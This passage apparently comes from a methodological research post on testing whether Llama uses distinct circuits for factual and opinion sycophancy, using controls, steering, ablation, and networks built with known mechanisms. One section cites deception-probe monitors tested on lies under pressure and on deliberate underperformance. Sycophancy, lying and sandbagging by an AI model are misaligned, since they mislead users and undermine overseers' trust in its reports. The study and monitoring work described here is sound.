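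They conclude that models handle different templates with different circuits, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find. Their evidence comes from older and much smaller models than Llama, and low overlap can also arise when several components do the same job. Under either explanation, two circuits for the same behavior subtype can look entirely separate. A study of sycophancy therefore needs the within-subtype control for circuits as well as for probes. If the circuits for statements ("The Nile flows from the Atlantic") and questions ("Doesn't the Nile flow from the Atlantic?") differ as much as those for facts and opinions, subtype does not explain the difference between the fact and opinion circuits.

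Repeating the study on other models shows how far the result extends. Unrelated models provide a stronger test than relatives of Llama, because a descendant probably inherits much of its parent's organization and agreement between the two adds little evidence. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes trained on a base model kept similar accuracy on two of its descendants in all four model families tested, even though the relevant direction rotated by up to 35 degrees.

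### Step 7: Test the procedure on networks with known mechanisms

The final step is to run the whole procedure on networks built to have one mechanism or two, and count how often it gives the wrong answer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, provide a way to build them. They start with a simple program and assign each of its parts to a component of a transformer, the type of network that language models use. Training then has three goals:

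1. The network gives the same answers as the program.
2. If activity from another input replaces a component's activity, the output changes exactly as the program's would if the same were done to the matching part.
3. If the component matches no part of the program, replacing its activity changes nothing.

Without the third goal, unassigned components can influence the output, and the network will not have the mechanism the researcher intended. Gupta and colleagues built 86 such transformers, and training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

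Their networks perform one task each, so a study of subtypes would need new ones. One design would use a single attention head to decide whether to give in on both facts and opinions, and the other would use a separate head for each. The two designs would respond identically to every input. The researcher would train 20 networks of each design, add complications found in real data, such as unequal noise and telltale wording, and give the networks to a colleague who doesn't know which is which.

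The results would supply the percentages missing from Davies's formula for the strength of the evidence. If the procedure reported distinct circuits in 18 of the 20 two-mechanism networks and 2 of the 20 one-mechanism networks, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, meaning that such a report is nine times as probable under two mechanisms as under one. Even with no false alarms in the 20 one-mechanism networks, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%, so the ratio might be only about 6.

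Error rates from these networks may not carry over to Llama. Most have at most four heads per layer, so each head has a large influence, and misleading double dissociations arise most easily in small networks. Larger test cases are starting to appear, such as the 35 models in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which are trained on natural language and have units that are interpretable by design. Copies of each model were saved at every tenth of its training. These models are useful for checking whether a method finds the right units, but a test of subtypes would also need a known circuit for each behavior.

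### Cost, and when a weaker claim is enough

Most of these controls take little extra work. Splitting a subtype or shuffling labels reuses saved activations and doesn't require retraining Llama. Generating and judging replies takes most of the work. Suppose the steering test covers two vectors at eight strengths each and 20 control vectors at two strengths, with 400 conversations per subtype, and the ablation test covers three sets of heads and 20 random sets, with 540 conversations per subtype. Including the unmodified model, the two tests would need about 71,500 replies, three quarters of them for controls. Baez and colleagues collected 6,000 from each model. Training 40 small networks would take another 40 to 320 hours on one processor.

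Many purposes don't require all this evidence. Someone who wants a better monitor needs to know only which probe works on which data. In tests by Natarajan and colleagues on one set of lies told under pressure, a probe designed for that kind of dishonesty raised the AUC from 0.374 to 0.697. On deliberate underperformance, a probe for concealment raised it from 0.518 to 0.657. On straightforward instructed lies, the best specialized probe gained only 0.001. These results can guide the choice of probe whether or not the kinds of deception have separate circuits.

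The first four steps are enough for someone who wants to reduce sycophancy by steering. Exploratory work, which aims to suggest hypotheses, needs even less, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts it from formal testing. The full design is for studies that conclude there are "distinct circuits" or "distinct mechanisms", and for anyone who plans to remove components from a model based on such a claim.

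### The evidence each claim needs

The claim that Llama encodes the two subtypes differently is the hardest to support, because it implies that no shared signal exists. Researchers can only search thoroughly and fail to find one. In a good search, they would train probes on several kinds of giving in, such as abandoning a calculation, a moral judgment or a piece of advice, and test them on a kind left out of training. If these probes repeatedly did no better than chance on that kind, while a probe trained on it did well, separate encoding would become the better explanation.

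| Claim | Result that would support it | Evidence for Llama so far |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted directions differ | The cosine between subtypes is far below the cosine between halves of one subtype | Strong: the cosine is −0.11, though nobody has compared halves |
| The encodings differ | Transfer loss exceeds the loss within a subtype, wording does not explain it, and probes trained on several kinds of giving in fail on new kinds | Weak: transfer is poor, but wording could explain it |
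| Different components produce the subtypes | Disabling each circuit's own heads reduces only its own subtype, shared heads matter little, and the circuits differ more than they do between wordings. The procedure rarely errs on networks with known mechanisms | None: nobody has tested it |
| Each subtype can change alone | One intervention changes factual sycophancy substantially and opinion sycophancy by less than 5 points, another does the reverse, and both results hold on new conversations | Partial: each subtype responds more to its own vector, but the other subtype's vector also changes it, by 11 or 19 points |
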